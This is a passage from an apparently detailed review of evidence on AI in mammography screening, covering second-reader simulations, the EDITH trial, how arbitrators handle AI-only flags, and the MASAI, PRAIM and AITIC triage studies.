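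Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, used Swedish records and three AI systems to measure how the length of follow-up affects the results. With 12 months of follow-up, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93%, because they had found nearly all the known cancers themselves. It fell to 73% with 24 months and 54% with 36. On the same mammograms, the AI systems matched the radiologists with 36 months of follow-up but did worse than them with 12 or 24. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months, which avoids most of this bias. Retrospective studies with only a year or two of follow-up probably underestimate the AI.

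Simulations of replacing a reader with AI also have to assume how to count cancers that only the AI flagged, and that assumption can determine whether detection appears to rise or fall. In the Australian cohort study *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, replacing one radiologist cut the total number of readings by 41.4% but slightly lowered the cancer detection rate. The AI had flagged interval cancers that the radiologists missed, but these did not count as detected because nobody had acted on the flags. Kelly and colleagues counted such flags as detections and reported a large rise in the detection rate.

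The effect of using AI also depends on which reader it replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either the first or the second reader in a population where the second readers were more experienced and more accurate. At the same AI threshold, replacing the second reader led to a lower cancer detection rate, but also to fewer recalls and false positives. A service whose senior staff usually do the second reading would lose more from replacing the second reader than an average figure suggests, unless it moved them to the first reading.

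The rise in arbitration is more consistent. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing the second reader with AI on 275,900 cases from seven sites in two countries. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the overall human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 prospective and retrospective studies with 1.03 million screens. Cancer detection was 1% higher with AI than with double reading (confidence interval 4% lower to 7% higher), and recalls did not change. The pool mixes second-reader systems with triage and detection support, so it does not isolate the effect of replacing the second reader. But it suggests that gains as large as those in Kelly and colleagues' simulation are not typical.

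In the Scottish GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues ran an AI called Mia alongside routine double reading of 10,889 women in the Grampian region (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). People reviewed the 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged for recall but the routine process had not recalled. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. In both Grampian and Stockholm, reviewers recalled between 4% and 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and about a fifth of those recalled had cancer.

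These flags led to the detection of 0.3 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened in Stockholm and 1.0 in Grampian. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, the equivalent figure before arbitration was 2.0. The programmes, products and thresholds differ, and Sweden screens women more often than Britain does, which leaves fewer cancers to find at each screen. Even so, much of the simulated gain would probably disappear once people had to decide whom to recall.

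GEMINI also simulated a more cautious way to replace the second reader. The AI served as the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader that the woman did not need a recall, and a human second reader read all other cases. At one threshold, this reduced the human workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, while still detecting all 106 cancers that routine screening had found. Combining this approach with the extra review of AI-flagged cases would have increased cancer detection by 10.4% and reduced the workload by up to 31%.

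About a hundred cancers are too few to rule out that the swap occasionally misses one, though, and another version that GEMINI simulated did miss one. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have three years of data on interval cancers. The AI also could not read roughly a tenth of the examinations it received, and an IT fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching it.

Simulations also assume that the remaining human would read the same way as before, but the readers in these records had a colleague who could catch their mistakes. At four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision.

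### The EDITH trial

A randomised trial can answer more of these questions because different groups of women go through different reading systems, and researchers can count the interval cancers in each group. The largest such trial in breast screening is EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned UK sites. That was well behind the April 2025 start given in the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, which covered the first announcement and mentioned five AI products.

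CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the planned size as nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives 660,000 and describes the design. EDITH randomises clinic days, so women screened at the same centre on the same day normally have their mammograms read in the same way. There are three groups of equal size:

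- In the control group, two people read each mammogram, as now.
- In the second-reader group, one person reads the mammogram and then the AI does, looking for cancers the person may have missed.
- In the triage group, the AI goes first. One person reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's verdict visible to them. Cases with very high scores always go to arbitration.

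Each centre uses all three methods and is randomly assigned one AI product. This prevents differences between centres from being mistaken for effects of the AI. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will also run the competing products on its mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine.

The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that a human expert will look at every image and that at least two will make the "final decisions about cancer detection". In the second-reader group, the second expert presumably becomes involved only if the first reader or the AI flags a woman's images. If neither does, she gets a normal result after one human reading. Women can opt out and have two human readers instead.

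Unlike ScreenTrustCAD, EDITH includes women with implants and others whose images the AI cannot read. These women get two human readers but still count in the group to which their clinic day was assigned. Including them will dilute any benefit, but it will show what a programme would get from adopting the AI.

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The AI groups must have no more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women, a far stricter limit than the 5-point margin on specificity described earlier, which Kelly and colleagues also used. The researchers want to see at least 1 extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, roughly the gain in the Swedish MASAI trial.

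The wording of the detection test leaves some doubt about how hard it will be to pass. The ISRCTN entry lists the hypothesis to be rejected as a difference of less than 1 per 1,000, whereas most trials would use no difference. With about 220,000 women in each group, chance could shift the measured difference by about 0.6 per 1,000 in either direction. A true gain of 1 per 1,000 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but it would usually fail a test that required the gain to be convincingly above 1 per 1,000. The entry, last edited in November 2025, has no protocol or statistical analysis plan attached that would clarify this.

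Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, along with arbitration rates, the size and grade of the cancers, AI failures, readers' behaviour and costs. If interval cancers occur at about 3 per 1,000, as they did in Kelly and colleagues' sample, each group will have around 660. The trial would then have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a fall of about 15%, or somewhat less once the analysis allows for grouping by clinic day. Google's AI marked the exact site of about 15% of interval cancers before any arbitration, so a system of similar quality might well produce a fall too small for even this trial to detect with confidence.

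EDITH will not relieve the staff shortage soon, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns. According to the registry entry, enrolment will end in November 2028 and the main analysis will follow soon afterwards, before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis has to wait until every woman has had her next screen or more than three years of follow-up, so late 2031 at the earliest. If recruitment instead takes three years from November 2026, as CNA's figure implies, the main results will come in about 2030 and the interval cancer results around the end of 2032.

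## What happens when the radiologist and the AI disagree

Most of the extra cancers that an AI could find in a screening programme reach arbitration flagged by the AI alone. Old records cannot show how arbitrators would have judged these flags, because they never saw them. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reused historical decisions instead. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, the simulation applied the original arbitration result or, if there had been no arbitration, the original second reader's opinion. A woman whom neither human reader had flagged was therefore never recalled, even if the AI flagged her. The simulated programme could gain a cancer only if the first reader had flagged it, the original arbitration had dismissed it and the AI also flagged it. At the other extreme, Kelly and colleagues counted every correct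 AI flag as a detection.

### Real arbitrators, old mammograms

Warren and colleagues asked real arbitrators to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI. They took the records of 25,000 women from each of two London centres, mostly from 2016, and ran Google's AI on the images. The AI could not process 4,354 cases, for example because the woman had implants, and another 44 had poor records. That left 45,602 women, of whom 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

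The study re-evaluated each woman's screening in two ways, once with her two original readers and once with the AI in place of the second. Whenever her centre's rule called for arbitration, a new pair of arbitrators decided. There were 3,449 such decisions with two human readers and 5,283 with the AI. The 22 arbitrators, all accredited screening readers, first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous round. Then they saw the first reader's notes, along with either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn. They did not see the AI's scores. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 worked examples.

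In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers flagged the woman, and "after" means that arbitration ended in a recall.

| | Number of women | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human plus AI, before | Human plus AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
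| Cancers found at the next round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Replacing the second reader with the AI was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity. But sensitivity rose by only 1.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 0.7-point loss to a 3.2-point gain. Before arbitration, the human and the AI had flagged 473 women with cancer, 70 more than the 403 flagged by the two humans. After arbitration, the difference was 9 (356 against 347).

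With 39 months of follow-up, one would expect a sensitivity near 50%. A system that repeated every original decision would find 352 of the 723 cancers, or 48.7%.

Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* highlighted that the AI identified 25% of interval cancers, a figure from before arbitration. After arbitration, one human reader and the AI together recalled 12 of the 136 women with interval cancers, while two human readers recalled 8.

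The arbitrators' decisions also differed considerably from those made in the real programme. Given the same images and the same two human opinions, they dismissed 26 women whose cancers the programme had found and recalled 21 whose cancers it had not. Some of this difference may be because they knew their decisions would not affect patients, which is a good reason to have redone the human arbitrations too.

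### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbitrators dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. The original programme had found 13 of these cancers at that screen; another 28 became interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. The 13 are the most worrying because dismissing them would have made the programme worse, while the other 80 were missed chances to improve it.

Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, so it is possible to check where the AI was pointing:

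| What the AI's boxes marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other spot | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only wrong places | 36 |

In the last group, the AI correctly flagged women who had cancer but marked the wrong location. An arbitrator would have found nothing suspicious inside the box, so dismissing the flag was reasonable. A radiologist quoted in RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* warns that scoring whole examinations gives an AI credit even if its mark is unrelated to the cancer. Wrong boxes may also have distracted the arbitrators. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

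Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbitrators' decisions. Something that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but the AI does not compare a woman's images with her previous ones. The arbitrators knew this and could make the comparison themselves. About 70 of the 93 women had earlier images, and the arbitrators reported that these had changed their decision in 65.7% of those cases (the paper's discussion section gives 71%). The figure was slightly lower, at 60.0%, for all arbitrated cases with earlier images and an AI reading.

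Warren and colleagues also point out that 75.3% of the overruled cancers had earlier images, compared with 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. First-time attenders, who have no earlier images, probably account for part of that gap. They were only 14% of Kelly and colleagues' sample, but readers flag them much more often, so they make up a large share of arbitration cases.

### Protection from false alarms, or lost warnings

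The AI flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly cleared 2,307 of them, or about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. If they had recalled all the women they cleared, with and without cancer, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to 9.2%, and only about one in 26 of the extra women would have had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Further tests would not have found all of those cancers. In the Swiss programme studied in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 13.5% of women with interval cancers had undergone further tests after the earlier screen, and those tests had found no cancer.

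Arbitration between human readers also misses some cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years. Consensus meetings dismissed 30,242 of them, of whom 117, about one in 260, later had an interval cancer. The dismissed women's odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both readers had passed. Their interval cancers had a median size of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes.

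Arbitration does its usual job fairly well on the AI's flags. But arbitrators judge by eye, and the main reason for adding an AI is that it may detect things people can't see. A purely visual check will tend to reject the flags where the AI has most to add. In at least 24 of the 93 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and two experienced people still decided against a recall.

### Distrust or invisible signs

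Arbitrators might dismiss these flags because they distrust the AI, or because there is little to see. In Stockholm, they treated flags from colleagues and from the AI differently. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues broke down the consensus decisions by who had flagged the woman. When both radiologists but not the AI had flagged her, the consensus discussion led to a recall 57.2% of the time, and 9 of the 360 women recalled had cancer. When one radiologist and the AI had flagged her, the recall rate was 38.6%, but 61 of the 244 women recalled had cancer.

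If the radiologists were choosier about the AI's flags, that alone would raise the share of recalled women who have cancer. But it cannot explain the whole difference, because the two groups were almost the same size before the discussion (629 and 632 women) and one yielded nearly seven times as many cancers as the other. The radiologists seem to have given too much weight to a colleague's agreement, or too little to the AI's.

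A cancer that only the AI flags can be serious. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* shows the mammogram of a 55-year-old woman whom only the AI had flagged. She was recalled after discussion and had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node. In the same article, the researchers caution that a low recall rate might reflect signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, rather than mistrust of the AI.

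*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides some evidence that distrust of machines is not the main reason second readers dismiss correct AI flags. The researchers told second readers only half the time whether the first opinion came from an AI or a person. The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't. If distrust were the main cause, hiding the source should have made more of a difference, though 13 cases are very few.

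If arbitrators are too dismissive, those who recall more of the women flagged only by the AI should find more cancers. The Stockholm results can be set beside those of the Scottish GEMINI study and of the German screening unit in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*:

| Flagged only by the AI | Women reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
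| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Grampian, Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| German unit | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |

The German arbitrators recalled about four times as large a share of these women but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This is weak evidence, because the programmes used different products and thresholds and the numbers of cancers are very small. Still, it gives little reason to think that telling arbitrators to trust the AI more would help much. Follow-up of the women dismissed in Stockholm should be more informative, because it will show how many develop interval cancers.

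Showing people fewer but stronger warnings may work better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" in German screening that warned radiologists about highly suspicious images. It produced a warning in only 0.9% of examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about nine cancers per 100 warnings. (Another reader might have caught some of these anyway.)

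Another option is to give arbitrators more to work with than the same mammogram. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* suggest a score threshold to help readers decide on extra imaging when the AI score is high but the mammogram shows no visible sign of cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a score and the suspected type of abnormality for each box the AI draws, including earlier images in the AI's assessment, and telling readers how past cases turned out. In their survey, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications, small bright specks that are often benign.

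### How the arbitration rule changes the result

English centres set their own arbitration rules. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* (2021), identified variation between services as a main theme of their research, which included two national surveys covering 49 units. The two centres in Warren and colleagues' study represent the main alternatives:

| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements only | Centre that arbitrates all proposed recalls |
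|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two humans | 891 (3.9%) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
| Arbitrations with human plus AI | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Increase in arbitrations | 142% | 22% |
| Recall rate, two humans | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Recall rate, human plus AI | 3.7% | 4.2% |

The AI reduced recalls only at the centre that arbitrated just the disagreements, probably because of that rule. There, a woman flagged by both readers went straight to further tests. About 750 women did so with two human readers, but only about 360 with a human and the AI, because the human and the AI agreed on fewer recalls (figures calculated from the published percentages). The other proposed recalls went to arbitration, where people could reject false alarms. At the other centre, arbitrators already reviewed every proposed recall, so the AI added no new check.

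Readers also seem to adapt to the rule. At the centre that arbitrated everything, the two human readers together flagged 11.2% of women without cancer, compared with 6.4% at the other centre. Arbitration then removed nearly all the difference. A threshold that suits one centre may therefore send too many cases to arbitration at another. In the prospective phase, Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the human-only level.

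Arbitrators may dismiss more cancers if they review every proposed recall. When both readers were human, arbitrators at the centre with this rule dismissed 18 of the 183 cancers that the programme had originally found there, compared with 8 of 169 at the centre where recalls skipped arbitration if both readers agreed on them. The difference could be due to chance.

Warren and colleagues estimated that, even with the extra arbitrations, the AI cut reading time by 36% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 44% at the other. They counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings. Applying that weight to their published counts gives savings of only about 33% and 34%, so they may have made some further assumption. The saving falls to about 31% at both centres after including the women whose images the AI could not process, who still need two human readers. This is close to the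 32% in Kelly and colleagues' simulation.

### Cancers that never reach arbitration

Arbitrators see only the women whom somebody has flagged, even at a centre that arbitrates every proposed recall.

Most women who later have an interval cancer never reach arbitration. In Martiniussen and colleagues' data, both radiologists had passed 80.7% of these women, consensus meetings had dismissed 12.8%, and further tests had cleared the remaining 6.5%. Even perfect arbitration would not have helped the women whom both radiologists passed.

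In Warren and colleagues' study, both human readers read 320 of the 723 cancers as normal. When the AI replaced the second reader, the number that both read as normal fell to 250. But those 250 included three cancers that the original second reader had caught. With the AI in that reader's place, those three women would have received a normal result without an arbitrator seeing their images.

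## AI that sorts mammograms for one, two or no human readers

When AI replaces the second reader, a person still looks at every mammogram. In triage, the AI score determines how many people look at each one. This uses radiologists' time well if low scores are reliable, because most mammograms are normal and get low scores. But the AI's worst errors are cancers with very low scores, and these get the least human attention.

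Three large studies have tried versions of this in working screening programmes. The Swedish trial MASAI sent most mammograms to a single radiologist (final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). PRAIM, the German "safety net" study mentioned earlier, kept two readers for every woman but labelled the images that the AI classified as normal (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The Spanish trial AITIC tested a method in which nobody reads the low-scoring images (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

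| | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised | Observational | Paired (both methods used for every woman) |
| Women | 105,934 | 463,094 | 31,301 |
| Low AI score | One reader | Two readers, with the image tagged "normal" | No reader |
| High AI score | Two readers, with AI marks | Two readers, with an alert if a reader sees nothing suspicious | Two readers, with AI support |

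### One reader for most women

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening (53,043 after exclusions) or to standard double reading (52,872), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

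The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with each score meant to cover about a tenth of all mammograms. Sossavi and colleagues set out the reading rules:

- For scores 1 to 7, one radiologist read the images, with no AI marks.
- For scores 8 and 9, one radiologist read them, with AI marks on suspicious areas.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read them, both with AI marks. If the woman was in the top 1% for risk, they recalled her unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

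If nine women in ten have one reader and the tenth has two, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that covers the trial's three main reports. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). In the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

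The single reader in MASAI was not independent of the AI. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, the radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them, so they could form an opinion before seeing the marks. But a radiologist who is the only reader can work out that the AI scored the woman below 10, and the absence of marks is also reassuring. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the only person who could still find it has some reason to expect a normal image. The radiologist may then miss more of the same cancers as the AI than if they didn't know its result.

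*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same held in Sweden, about one in eight of the cancers that double reading finds would have had one reader instead of two under MASAI's rules. The same version gave the top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, which human readers had missed or could not yet see. Under MASAI's rules, those would have had two readers who could see the AI's marks.

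MASAI tested the whole arrangement, so its results already include any harm from the single reader's reliance on the AI. On average, the gain from the AI's marks and scores clearly outweighed the loss from having fewer readers. But the trial was too small to show whether results were worse for some rare type of cancer.

### The 12% fall in interval cancers

The main outcome of MASAI was the interval cancer rate. After two years, there had been 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the results are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate with AI to an 18% higher one.

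Gommers and colleagues had set the non-inferiority margin at a 20% rise in interval cancers, and AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% rise, which would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and many others repeated the figure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist, calls the reduction clinically relevant. The count is correct, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about four times in ten. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, rightly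 calls the reduction nonsignificant.

A fall is still more likely than a rise, given these numbers. But a trial with Sweden's rate of interval cancers would need about 580,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have a four in five chance of confirming a true 12% fall. EDITH, the large British trial, will be better able to detect a fall, because interval cancers are more common when women are screened every three years, as they are in England, but it too is likely to miss one much smaller than 15%.

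The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous:

| Interval cancers | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Of a type other than luminal A, which is usually the slowest-growing | 43 | 59 |

All three differences favour AI, but the categories overlap, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Each difference is also small enough to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

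Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and this difference was statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity seems to settle the matter in the AI's favour, but it depends mostly on the extra cancers found at screening. Working backwards from the published percentages, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. With the interval cancers added to the denominator, that gives:

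AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had the same number of interval cancers as the control group, 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as a dangerous one does.

Miranda Gómez also lists reasons why other programmes might not get the same results. MASAI used one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. The screening interval also matters, because Swedish women have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, so a cancer that a single reader misses has less time to grow than it would in England. Lund University says many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI this way.

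### Tagging normal images in Germany

PRAIM covered 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Its AI, made by Vara, classified an examination only when its confidence was high. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. The highly suspicious ones could trigger the safety net. Radiologists read the rest without a classification from the AI.

The safety net showed a warning and the suspicious area only after the radiologist had called the images normal, so the radiologist had to form an opinion before learning that the AI disagreed. The "normal" tag, by contrast, was visible in the list of cases before the radiologist opened the images. This timing protects against a person's misses much better than against the AI's. The PRAIM researchers suggest that the tags may reduce recalls through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's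 suggestion even when it is wrong.

With AI, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are statistical estimates and differ quite a lot from the raw counts:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
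|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment was necessary because the women were not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the software that displayed the AI's results, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Some radiologists used the AI software to read quickly through the images it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because, for part of the study, the AI software could not enlarge all four views at once, and marks made in one program did not display properly in the other at consensus meetings. As a result, the AI group had more easy cases, with 59.4% of its images tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group.

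The researchers changed their analysis plan to deal with this. For each examination, they estimated how likely that pair of readers was to use the AI software on an image with that tag, and they gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. This approach is sensible, and the gain in detection held up under several other methods. But the weighting balances only the factors included in it, which in the main analysis were the readers and whether the AI had tagged the image normal. If radiologists also tended to move the most suspicious of the untagged images to their usual software, the AI group would still have had too few cancers and too few women who needed a recall. The study would then underestimate both the detection rate and the recall rate with AI.

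To check for bias, the researchers analysed a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 17.6%, but it could explain half of it.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what people find among the images that the AI calls normal. Across both groups, screening found 45 cancers among 262,055 such examinations, about one in 5,800. The two groups differed:

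| Examinations tagged normal | At least one reader used the AI software | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsied, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Readers who did not use the AI software found cancers among these images almost twice as often as those who did. The readers who used it sent just as many of these women to consensus meetings and recalled slightly more of them, which is evidence against the idea that the tag made them less careful. The difference could also come from how radiologists chose their cases, and with 45 cancers it is only just larger than chance would usually produce. If the lower rate does reflect missed cancers, the AI group missed about 16, far fewer than the 204 cancers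 diagnosed after safety-net warnings.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Reading time would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of readings, because radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on an image tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. At those speeds, skipping the 59.4% of images tagged normal in that group would save about 46% of the reading time.

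### No human reader for two thirds of women

AITIC tested this step in a real programme in Córdoba that screens women aged 50 to 71 every two years. Every woman's images had ordinary double reading without AI, so none of the women depended on the AI alone. In a parallel process, the same version of Transpara as in MASAI first scored the images. Those scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read those scoring 8 to 10.

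OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

| | Double reading | AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 (−63.6%) |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 (+15.2%) |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% (+14.8%) |

The rise in detection was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 6.6% to 24.4%. The recall rate failed its non-inferiority test, which allowed an increase of up to 5%, as even the lower end of the confidence interval was a 9.0% increase. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%, with roughly 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers.

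The paired design shows which cancers each method missed. Together they found 252, including 54 that only the AI method found and 24 that only ordinary double reading found. The AI had cleared 11 of those 24 as low-risk, so nobody would have looked at the images under the AI method. Radiologists with AI support had looked at the other 13 and missed the cancer.

This comparison separates the effects of triage and AI support, which MASAI could not do. Among the images that people read in both processes, the AI method gained 54 cancers and lost 13, a net gain of 41. Leaving the low-risk images unread saved readings but missed 11 cancers. The overall gain therefore came from the AI-supported reading of the other images. On these figures, a programme that used the same support for high-scoring images but kept two readers for everyone could have found 239 cancers instead of 228.

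Other evidence supports this. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of triage, most of them simulations on old records, and found almost the same detection rate as with double reading (2% higher, confidence interval 2% lower to 7% higher), with 11% fewer recalls. An earlier study in Córdoba, also in their review, added AI support to double reading without removing any readers. Detection was 9.0 per 1,000, compared with 5.8 before the AI, although other changes can easily distort before-and-after comparisons.

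*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. These figures aren't equivalent, because the 11 include only cancers the AI cleared, while the 54 include all those missed by ordinary double reading. The AI method missed 24 in total, which is about half as many as double reading rather than a fifth.

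### The 11 cancers that the AI cleared

The Spanish programme used both ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer assembles them into thin slices through the breast. Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The overall gain in detection came from ordinary mammograms:

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
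| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in human readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers detected | +1.6 per 1,000 | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |
| Cancers cleared by the AI but found by double reading | 2 | 9 |
| Cleared examinations per such cancer | About 5,400 | About 1,000 |

(The last row is calculated from the published workload figures.) The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to PRAIM's one in 5,800, despite the different product and country, but with so few cancers the agreement may be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis. Tomosynthesis may let people see subtle cancers that the AI has not learned to recognise as well.

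Simulated triage of tomosynthesis examinations has also missed some cancers. In a Malmö simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, leaving out only the lowest-scoring half of the examinations reduced detection from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, a loss of about 6 cancers out of 127. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the 11 cleared cancers were 5.6% of those that double reading found.

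Most of the 11 were subtle. ScreenPoint Medical reports that for 91% of them, which fits ten out of 11, only one of the two ordinary readers had flagged the cancer. So if the programme had sent the low-risk images to one person, as MASAI did, that person would probably have found about six. Finding them would have taken 19,917 readings, or about 3,300 for each cancer, which is about 23 hours at Norway's median of 25 seconds a reading. By comparison, English second readers find one extra cancer in every 1,284 readings.

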